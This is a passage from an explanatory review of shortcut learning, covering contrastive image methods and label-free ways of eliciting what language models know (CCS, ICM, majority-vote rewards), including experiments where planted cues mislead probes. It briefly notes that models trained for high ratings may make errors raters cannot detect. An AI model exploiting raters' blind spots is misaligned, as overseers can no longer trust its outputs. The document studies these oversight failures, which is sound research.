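When Minderer and colleagues applied the lens to SimCLR, it mainly reduced saturation and blurred fine detail, much like two of the alterations Chen and colleagues had chosen by hand. In a separate test, Minderer and colleagues removed jitter and blur from SimCLR's recipe. The lens improved on this weakened recipe but did no better than the full one. They give no figures for this test, so it is hard to say how much of colour distortion's benefit the lens can provide.

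The penalty for changing pixels also limits which cues the lens can remove. Slightly shifting the colour of a whole picture changes every pixel, so the penalty is large. When the network had to predict how two patches of a photograph are arranged, the lens could replace greyscale conversion but not the step that standardises each patch's colours, and Minderer and colleagues think the penalty is the reason.

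### Hiding a cue only some of the time

*Feature Dropout* disputes the usual explanation that augmentation teaches the network to ignore whatever it changes. Enough brightness shifts in a row turn any picture completely white, so a network that completely ignored brightness would have to give every picture the same output. Some later tasks also need brightness, such as telling the time of day.

The paper proposes that augmentation helps by hiding a feature in some training pairs and leaving it usable in others. The network can't rely on that feature alone, so it learns more features, but keeping the first one still helps with some pairs.

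To test this, the paper uses a *viewmaker*, a network that alters pictures to make the contrastive task as hard as possible. Like the lens, it can make only limited changes. It differs in also receiving random numbers, so it alters the same picture differently each time. The experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, a digit or a letter drawn on top, and trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy, averaged over three runs except for the plain photographs.

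| Pictures | Object in the photograph: viewmaker | Object: SimCLR's alterations | Added symbol: viewmaker | Added symbol: SimCLR's alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs | 84.5% | 86.2% | – | – |
| With a shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With a digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| With a letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The viewmaker often covered the digits with marks that made them unreadable, yet the network learned to recognise them better than it did with SimCLR's standard augmentations. Its accuracy on the objects behind the digits also rose by 10.5 points. An augmentation can therefore destroy a feature in many views without stopping the network from learning it. With letters, the viewmaker also improved letter recognition, but it lowered object accuracy by 2.9 points.

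The paper also proves a related result for a network that only multiplies its input by learned weights. When the network has partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature in one of the two views makes the next training step improve the other features more, on average. This holds if the other features are still poorly learned and the weights are small. The result agrees with the gradient of the contrastive loss, where a pair that the network already matches contributes little to learning anything else. In simulations, adding noise partway through training helped the network learn the weaker features faster, but it learned the dominant one slightly less well.

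The two explanations of augmentation overlap more than the argument suggests. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes, a network trained with colour distortion kept almost no information about the background's hue. A network can therefore learn to ignore a cue almost completely if augmentation disrupts it often enough. Neither explanation predicts exactly how much of the cue the network retains, which probably depends on how often the cue remains useful for matching.

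### Changing the similarities instead of the pictures

A simpler way to make matching harder is to use more difficult negatives. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* tried this by drawing negatives more often if their outputs resembled the view's. On Trifeature, the artificial pictures that vary in colour, shape and texture, this improved the features for shape and texture but worsened those for colour, as lowering the temperature did.

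The paper's alternative is *implicit feature modification*, or IFM. Instead of editing pictures, it moves the encoder's outputs. It pushes the partner's output away from the view's and pulls each negative's output towards it, by the amounts that raise the loss most within a fixed limit, ε. The idea is to weaken whatever feature currently separates the partner from the negatives. The best move has an exact formula, so IFM needs no second network. It simply subtracts ε from the partner's similarity and adds ε to each negative's. In the notation used for SimCLR, the loss becomes

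$$\ell^{\varepsilon}_{i,j}=\log\left(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{k}e^{(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)-\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))/\tau}\right)$$

where k runs over the negatives. Setting ε to zero gives back the ordinary loss. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and modified losses, so that the network also keeps learning from the original features.

The formula shows that IFM acts mainly on pairs the network has already solved, which are the pairs where colour hinders the learning of other features. In the example of the fox and the boat, matching by colour gave the partner 99% of the probability, which left only 1% of the full pull for learning anything else. With ε and τ both at 0.1, the modified loss lowers the partner's probability to 93% and raises the pull to 7%. If the network is still far from finding the partner, the sum is much larger than 1, and IFM adds little more to the loss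 than the constant 2ε/τ, which has no effect on training.

It doesn't single out colour, though, so the network could also lower the modified loss by making its colour features sharper. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the modified loss differs from the ordinary one only by that constant. An encoder that leaves out a feature can then still reach the best possible score, as it can with the ordinary loss.

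In practice, IFM improved the features. On Trifeature, it raised accuracy for colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet100, a 100-category version of ImageNet, it raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. Those networks already trained with standard augmentation, so the result doesn't show whether IFM could replace colour distortion.

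The results for lung scans were mixed. With ε at 0.1, the features explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but accuracy at grading a type of emphysema fell from 49.6% to 48.2%. Setting ε to 1.0 raised the grading accuracy slightly, to 50.0%, but removed most of the improvement on the lung-function measure.

### Keeping everything the views share

A contrastive network can stop learning once it can pick out the other view of the same picture from the batch. In the paper that tested SimCLR with random patches, Wang and colleagues proposed a zero-flow encoder with a stricter goal. Its output for one view should contain all the information in that view that helps predict the other. A code that only identifies the picture in the batch doesn't meet this goal, because it leaves the second view's contents largely unpredicted.

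Checking this condition means comparing two distributions for the second view, one based on the whole first view and the other based only on the encoder's output for it. Wang and colleagues do this with a *rectified flow*, a tool from image generation. They take one sample from each distribution, X and X′, and train a network to predict the difference X′ − X from the point halfway between them. If the distributions are the same, swapping X and X′ gives an equally likely pair with the same halfway point and the opposite difference, so the best prediction is zero. They also proved that if the prediction is zero at every point, the distributions are the same. Training therefore adjusts the encoder to bring this prediction as close to zero as possible. The encoder's output must also be small, or the encoder could just copy the whole view.

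The random patches that reduced SimCLR to guessing did not lower the zero-flow encoder's accuracy. On STL-10 it rose from 49.8% with clean pictures to 52.2% with patched ones, and on ImageNet from 6.2% to 7.0%. Pictures rebuilt from the encoder's output included the patch, so it had learned the useless cue as well as some of the real content. Wang and colleagues also gave each grey picture of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST collection a random colour. The encoder's output still showed the shapes of the clothes, though the evidence for this is a set of examples, not a score.

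This robustness came with weaker features overall. On clean STL-10 pictures, SimCLR scored 20 points higher with the same small encoder. The masked autoencoder did slightly better than the zero-flow encoder on the patched versions of all three larger datasets, though with a different kind of network. The test also put SimCLR at an unusual disadvantage, because the crops always covered at least 80% of the picture and so nearly always included the corner patch. SimCLR's standard crops can cover as little as 8%, and many would have missed the patch.

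### Rebuilding the picture

Reconstructing the picture protected the masked autoencoder from the patch, much as it protected the autoencoder trained on RandBit from the random bits. But surface texture helps a network fill in a picture, so reconstruction may encourage the network to rely on texture. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) trained a masked autoencoder on ImageNet-100 and tested it on pictures repainted in other styles. After 1,600 passes through the training data, its accuracy was 70.3% on ordinary photographs and 12.6% on the repainted ones.

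Some of that gap must come from the repainting itself, because a network trained on repainted pictures never scored above 27.6% on them. Fu and colleagues also stress that accuracy on repainted pictures peaked after 1,000 passes and then fell, while accuracy on photographs kept rising. They take this as a sign that the network was relying less on structure and more on texture. The fall was only 0.7 points, so it is weak evidence on its own.

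Repainting the training pictures was the obvious remedy, but when the network had to rebuild the same repainted picture it was given, it learned to copy the style. Fu and colleagues call this a second-order shortcut.

Their method, HyGDL, combines reconstruction with matching in three steps:

1. A student network receives the repainted picture and a slowly updated teacher receives the original. Training pulls their outputs together, so that the output depends less on style.
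2. The average direction of the two outputs counts as content. Whatever part of an output lies at right angles to that direction counts as style.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original from a partly hidden copy of it plus the original's style. It also rebuilds the repainted version from the same partly hidden original plus the other style.

The third step gives the network little reason to store style together with content, because the decoder receives the right style separately. (The main experiments use two content directions instead of one.)

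On PACS, a test of recognising objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, HyGDL averaged 58.1%, compared with 52.7% for a masked autoencoder with repainted pictures and 50.1% for the second version of SimCLR. Removing the matching step lowered HyGDL's score to 51.8%, while removing the reconstruction of the original lowered it to 37.7%. This suggests that reconstruction matters more, although Fu and colleagues call matching the most critical part.

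### What the network uses next

Removing colour from images doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the intended features. Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025), in *CytoNet*, trained SimCLR on microscope images of thin slices of human brain, each about 4 millimetres across. The images were grey, so the network couldn't match them by hue. They wanted it to recognise areas of the cerebral cortex, which differ in how their cells are arranged.

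The first sign of a problem was SimCLR's low score when Schiffer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its features to identify 113 areas. With a ResNet-50, the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.25. A larger network trained from scratch on the labels reached 0.60. Increasing the number of unlabelled training images from 200,000 to a million lowered SimCLR's score to 0.15.

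To find out what the network had learned, they picked four images at random and, for each, looked up the three images with the most similar features. The matches mostly shared the shape of the tissue or the pattern of blood vessels, and often came from different areas of the cortex. Four examples are too few to show how common this is, but together with the low scores they make it very plausible that the network used a shortcut. Both views of an image contain the same vessels and folds, and the usual changes to intensity, noise and geometry don't remove them. Stronger changes might, but could also distort the arrangement of the cells.

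Schiffer and colleagues therefore changed which images count as partners. Their network, CytoNet, learns to give similar outputs to images from nearby places in the cortex, including places in different brains. The weight of a pair depends on the distance d between the two locations:

$$\omega=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=10\text{ mm}$$

Two images 10 millimetres apart get a weight of 0.61, and two images 30 millimetres apart get 0.01. The network never receives the locations themselves. Neighbouring images usually come from the same or a similar area but contain different vessels, so vessels become a poor cue. With the same ResNet-50 and 200,000 images, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.64.

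Even the new task may have exposed another cue, differences in staining between slices. CytoNet's features predict well how far forward in the brain an image lies, and Schiffer and colleagues note that these differences may partly explain this, because the slices are ordered from back to front. Images from the same slice share their stain and are often close together, so matching by stain could help with the new task. The ResNet-50's score also fell to 0.32 on brains that neither stage of training had included. Schiffer and colleagues can't yet tell whether the network has learned real differences between individual brains or differences in how the laboratory prepared them.

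One of the cues in SimCLR itself came from batch normalisation, the ResNet's rescaling step, which left traces of which processor had handled a view. Suppose 128 processors share a batch of 4,096 pictures, and each handles both views of 32 pictures. A network that recognised the processor would have 63 candidates for a view's match instead of 8,191. That alone could lower the loss from 9.0 to 4.1, without any information about the picture's contents.

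No one would have found this cue by looking at the pictures, and changing the lens could probably do little about it. According to Chen and colleagues, the sign of such a shortcut is that the network gets better at matching views without learning better features.

In both cases, researchers needed a measure other than the training loss to find the problem. Schiffer and colleagues had labels for the areas of the cortex and knew which similarities between images were irrelevant. On data without such labels or experts, a network that matched images by their blood vessels might look successful.

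### When the easy feature is the useful one

Colour distortion, repainting and CytoNet's distances all require someone to decide in advance what the network should ignore. The lens and the viewmaker don't, because they disrupt whatever makes the task easy. But a feature that makes the task easy can also be useful. When Minderer and colleagues trained a network to predict rotation, the lens altered the eyes and noses of dogs before it altered their legs. A dog's face makes it easy to tell which way up the picture is, but it is also one of the best clues that the picture shows a dog.

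SimCLR provides a measured example. Every strength of lens that Minderer and colleagues tried lowered its ImageNet accuracy below the usual 68.9%, and stronger lenses lowered it more. The lens made the network rely more on shape, raising the share of shape-based decisions from 29% to over 40% on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. But colour and fine texture help to recognise ImageNet's categories. Minderer and colleagues then adjusted the networks to 19 other tasks:

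| Tasks | SimCLR | SimCLR with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Specialised pictures, such as medical and satellite images | 74.7 | 76.9 |
| Structured tasks, such as counting objects or judging distance | 33.8 | 40.2 |
| Average over all 19 | 48.8 | 51.5 |

The same change to the features improved performance on counting but reduced it on ordinary photographs, so whether what the lens removed counts as a shortcut depends on the task.

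To address this problem, Minderer and colleagues run each picture through the encoder with and without the lens and join the two outputs. They say this ensures that removing shortcuts never reduces the information in the features. The joined output does contain at least as much information as the lensed output alone. But the encoder was trained with the lens, so even its output for the untouched picture may lack something that an ordinary encoder would have learned. SimCLR's lower accuracy suggests that this can happen.

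The viewmaker leaves an easy feature intact in some views, so the network can still learn it. This protection is also incomplete, since object accuracy on plain photographs was 1.7 points lower than with SimCLR's usual alterations.

IFM is less likely to remove a useful easy feature, because half of its loss is the ordinary loss, which still rewards the network for using that feature. On Trifeature, colour was the easy feature, and IFM improved it along with the others. The zero-flow encoder should keep an easy feature whether or not it is useful, as it kept the random patch. In a small output, though, each useless feature leaves less room for useful ones.

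HyGDL treats style as unwanted from the start. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that texture can be very informative for telling similar categories apart, but their main comparisons test recognition across styles, where ignoring texture should help. A task such as identifying fabrics might need the part of the output that HyGDL sets aside as style.

CytoNet has the same limitation. Its training makes the network less likely to match images by their blood vessels. This is useful for mapping the areas of the cortex, but the SimCLR network that Schiffer and colleagues rejected might work better for studying the brain's blood supply.

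## Does the same thing happen when language models are trained or probed by agreement?

An agreement objective scores a network only on how its outputs for different views compare. If two features are equally stable across views and separate the inputs equally well, encoders that output either one get the same score, regardless of what the features mean or which one people want. This follows from the formula for the loss, so it holds for text as well as pictures. The claim that training tends to settle on the easiest shared feature is empirical and has exceptions, such as the DINOv2 networks that learned good features from crops with undistorted colours.

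### Numbers added to photographs and captions

Networks that match photographs with captions fall between pictures and text, because one view is the photograph and the other is its caption. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) created a shortcut by giving each photograph its own number, which they pasted onto the photograph and added to the end of its captions. They did this after the usual augmentations, so no crop could cut the number off.

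The experiment used VSE++, a small network trained from scratch, and CLIP, a large network that had already learned to match images with text and was then fine-tuned. Each network had to find the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption. Both got perfect scores when the test photographs and captions carried numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before the fine-tuning.

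When only the photographs or only the captions had numbers, CLIP's score didn't drop and VSE++'s dropped only slightly. The numbers therefore did harm because the photograph and its caption shared them, not because they covered part of the picture. Drawing the numbers at random from a larger range did more damage, as adding bits did in the RandBit experiments.

CLIP had useful features before the fine-tuning, but further training on an easy shared signal made it worse at the original task. So good initial features don't protect a network if its weights keep changing during training. Bleeker and colleagues also tried two remedies: implicit feature modification, and making the network reconstruct a separate language model's representation of the caption. Both helped, but scores stayed below those of networks trained without the numbers.

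### Consistency in place of labels

People usually steer language models with answers they have written or ratings they have given. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained for high ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. Both problems get worse on questions that people can't grade. But true answers don't contradict each other, and anyone can check for contradictions without knowing which answers are true. Several methods therefore use consistency instead of labels.

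Burns and colleagues call their method *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and runs both through a language model. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, at the end of each text. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum of the activations and squashes it to a value p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts only the probe, to minimise the average over all questions of

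$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the other term, which is 0.25 for such a probe, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

A probe can bring this loss to exactly zero through an obvious shortcut, giving 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". Its answer to every question is then "Yes". Burns and colleagues removed this cue by *normalisation*, subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. The probe's weighted sums then average zero within each group, so the ending alone can't separate them.

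Normalisation serves the same purpose as colour distortion in SimCLR, but it removes only the average effect of the ending. If the ending's effect on the activations varies with the text before it, that variation remains. CCS relies on some of this variation, because whether "Yes" is true depends on the question.

Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

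They also began the prompts with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only limited evidence that knowledge survives misleading text, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the prefix. Correct answers in the prefix also had much the same effect as absurd ones, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop.

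### Planted words and planted opinions

CCS is based on the idea that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a probe zero loss, even whether the question has an even number of letters. If the feature h has a value of 0 or 1, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text makes both terms of the loss zero.

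The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting features in the prompts. In their main experiments, they compared CCS with two simpler methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts the pairs into two clusters. The researchers ran each method 50 times from different random starts.

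In two of the experiments, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. In the third, it was to pick the topic of a text.

| What they added to the prompts | What CCS found | What PCA and k-means found |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" at the end, at random | The added word, with 100% accuracy in many runs | The added word, with high accuracy |
| The opinion of an expert called Alice, at random | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |
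| Examples in which Alice is always wrong about companies | Alice's wrong answers on companies, in almost half the runs | Mostly the right answers |

With the random words, accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

It is odd that a linear probe could find "Banana". A word that shifted both activations in the same way would raise or lower both probabilities together, which the consistency term penalises. The model's activations must therefore combine the word with the answer in some way, and it isn't clear why a language model would do this. The Alice result makes more sense, since it would be useful for a language model to represent whether an answer matches an opinion stated just before. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only be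 detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, which requires no representation of what Alice believes.

The effect also depends on how prominent the cue is. A model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

PCA has no consistency term, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, PCA scored 70.1% and CCS scored 71.2%. The consistency requirement therefore seems to have little effect on what CCS finds, and both methods mostly find whatever differs most within the pairs. For PCA, "easiest" means exactly "having the largest variance", much as in Xue and colleagues' analysis of contrastive training.

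### After one cue is gone

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left after normalisation removes the "Yes" and "No" endings. The paper's method sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which also removes a cue that divides the clusters.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this on a more natural cue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found no appreciable improvement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, one right and one wrong solution to a school maths problem, and added that a professor had reached the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the researchers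 instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most harm because it is the most salient of the three features. That is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so the explanation is circular in the same way as calling colour easy because networks learn it first.

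They also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA directions. A probe trained on labelled, easy number comparisons also failed, so agreement objectives can't be the whole cause. A model of this size may also not know many of the facts.

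Normalisation can remove the signal people want, just as colour distortion can remove the coat colour that distinguishes cat breeds. If the training solutions are all correct or all wrong, whether a text ends by calling its solution true or false determines whether the text itself is true. Subtracting the average for each ending should then remove the information about truth too. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all of them were wrong, both methods did as well as with a balanced set or better, which this reasoning doesn't explain.

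### Labels that predict one another

The best results for label-free training come from a method that adds a different kind of agreement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds *mutually predictable*, meaning that it can guess each label from all the others. For a set D of examples x with labels y, the score is

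$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

where P is the model's probability for a label given the rest of the set, I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two. The search usually starts with about eight random labels, then picks one example at a time, labels it, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues call the method internal coherence maximisation, or ICM.

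Mutual predictability has its own shortcut, giving every example the same label. The contradiction count is meant to prevent this. If the method calls answer A better than B, it can't also call B better than A. Without this rule, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example when it compared chatbot replies, but rarely on questions of fact.

Logical consistency alone does not determine the labels, so the choice depends on the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Labelling the first two true and their reverses false is consistent, but so is the opposite labelling. The model's prior understanding of the word "harmless" makes the first labelling more probable, whereas the CCS loss does not favour either one.

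The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from benchmarks or people, and with CCS probes. In the last row, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | ICM | Benchmark or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
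| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Identifying the male author | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

Human annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that most people lack. Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained on production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, judged the assistants, so the result depends partly on which replies that model scores highly.

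They also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. The model had to choose the better of two poems, and the undisclosed rule was that better poems mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no information about this rule, so no label-free method could have done well, but the result shows that ICM can find only a concept that the model already connects with the task.

### Rewards from majority vote

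Another method has a language model generate several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. The answers act as views of the question, and agreement between them replaces the answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that answered 0 to every question would always earn the full reward, because its answers would all match.

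Yet such training often works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the effect that questions in a batch have on one another. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in a question's answers came from its own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. In a batch of B questions, errors that point in unrelated directions grow in proportion to √B, while a signal that the questions share grows in proportion to B. Wrong votes therefore cancel out in a large batch unless they are wrong in the same way.

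They tested this by flipping some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on response length. The table shows how closely the resulting expected training step matched the step from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the two steps have the same direction, and sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
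| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority vote scored 1.00 on the same responses, and 7.5% of its rewards were wrong. Its errors were specific to single questions and behaved like random errors.

This distinction helps to explain why colour is such a damaging shortcut. The same few colour filters help to match almost every picture, so the training updates that strengthen them probably add up across a batch, as errors from a shared rule do. A coincidence that helps to match only one picture would have little effect on the combined update.

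Wilson and colleagues kept 134 hard maths problems out of training, and the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. On a standard set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct rewards raised it to 84.5%. All the training runs used one Qwen model, and models in that family have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which weakens these gains as evidence for majority vote.

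Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail where errors recur across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions. They didn't test this, and their evidence comes from maths, where wrong answers tend to differ from one problem to the next.

### Where the comparison with colour breaks down

SimCLR starts with random weights and must learn every feature it uses, so an easy cue can keep it from learning others. A CCS probe leaves the language model unchanged and selects among features that earlier training has already built. If it selects the wrong feature, the model still contains the right one, and a few labels may be enough to find it. Fine-tuning is closer to SimCLR because it changes the model itself, and the CLIP experiment shows that this can make existing features less useful.

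A linear probe also has less capacity than an encoder. SimCLR's z can represent both colour and shape, but a CCS probe has only one direction, so it can capture only one feature. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 directions, which made the labels more robust to some of the misleading features but didn't solve the problem.

The most important difference is that anyone can compute a colour histogram, change it and see whether matching gets harder, but there is no similar test for truth. The things a model or probe might pick up instead of truth are also harder to list. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would be useful to a model trained to predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules wouldn't exclude them.

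The counterpart of colour jitter would be to vary a suspected cue separately in the two texts. For example, Alice's opinion could be chosen at random for each text. Half the time, the two opposite answers would then both match her opinion or both contradict it, and a probe that relied on the match would be penalised. This works only for a cue that someone has thought of. SimCLR's designers could also see from labelled pictures that colour distortion had helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail without anyone noticing on questions that nobody can grade.

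### Could truth be the easiest signal?

An agreement objective goes wrong only if some other shared signal is easier to learn than the intended one. Knowing what is true helps to predict many kinds of text, so a capable language model may represent truth so prominently that label-free methods find it first. If so, the preference for easy shared signals that harms SimCLR's features when crops have no colour distortion would help these methods find truth.

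*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalises this idea by showing that several label-free methods, including ICM, exactly or approximately maximise the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its own behaviour. This is equivalent to finding the behaviour with the shortest description in the model's terms. "Easy" then means easy for a model that has already learned from a lot of text, rather than for an untrained network processing pixels. The paper proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data, but this condition is hard to check on questions without known answers.

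Several results support the optimistic view. CCS could sometimes find a good direction from a single pair of texts, though its accuracy then varied a lot between datasets. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which included quite different tasks, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of the reviews. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, where a model that labelled by common belief should do badly, ICM fell moderately short of benchmark labels with an eight-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one. The models may have seen these public benchmarks during pretraining, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, although the data for the Claude assistant can't have had that problem.

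Pretraining seems to matter in reinforcement learning too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models improved on maths and science with rewards derived from their own outputs. Llama models failed to generalise, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. A small Llama model succeeded after further pretraining on maths and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The models that failed also did poorly with moderately noisy labels, so their weakness wasn't specific to training by agreement.

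However, Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and its probes still followed Alice. Canavan and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are, because few of them contain anything more salient than truth. In maths solutions, for example, little else divides the examples as cleanly as whether they are correct. Political statements also differ in an obvious feature other than truth, and the methods usually picked up that feature instead.

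Neither group has quite tested the other's claim. Canavan and colleagues tested misleading features only on an eight-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and left out methods that fine-tune the model. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels the examples in its own prompt. On comments where toxicity competed with sexual explicitness, it was the only method that didn't clearly favour toxicity. Wen and colleagues showed that ICM works on standard tasks and fails on a concept that isn't salient to the model, but they didn't add a strong competing feature to a task that ICM could otherwise solve.
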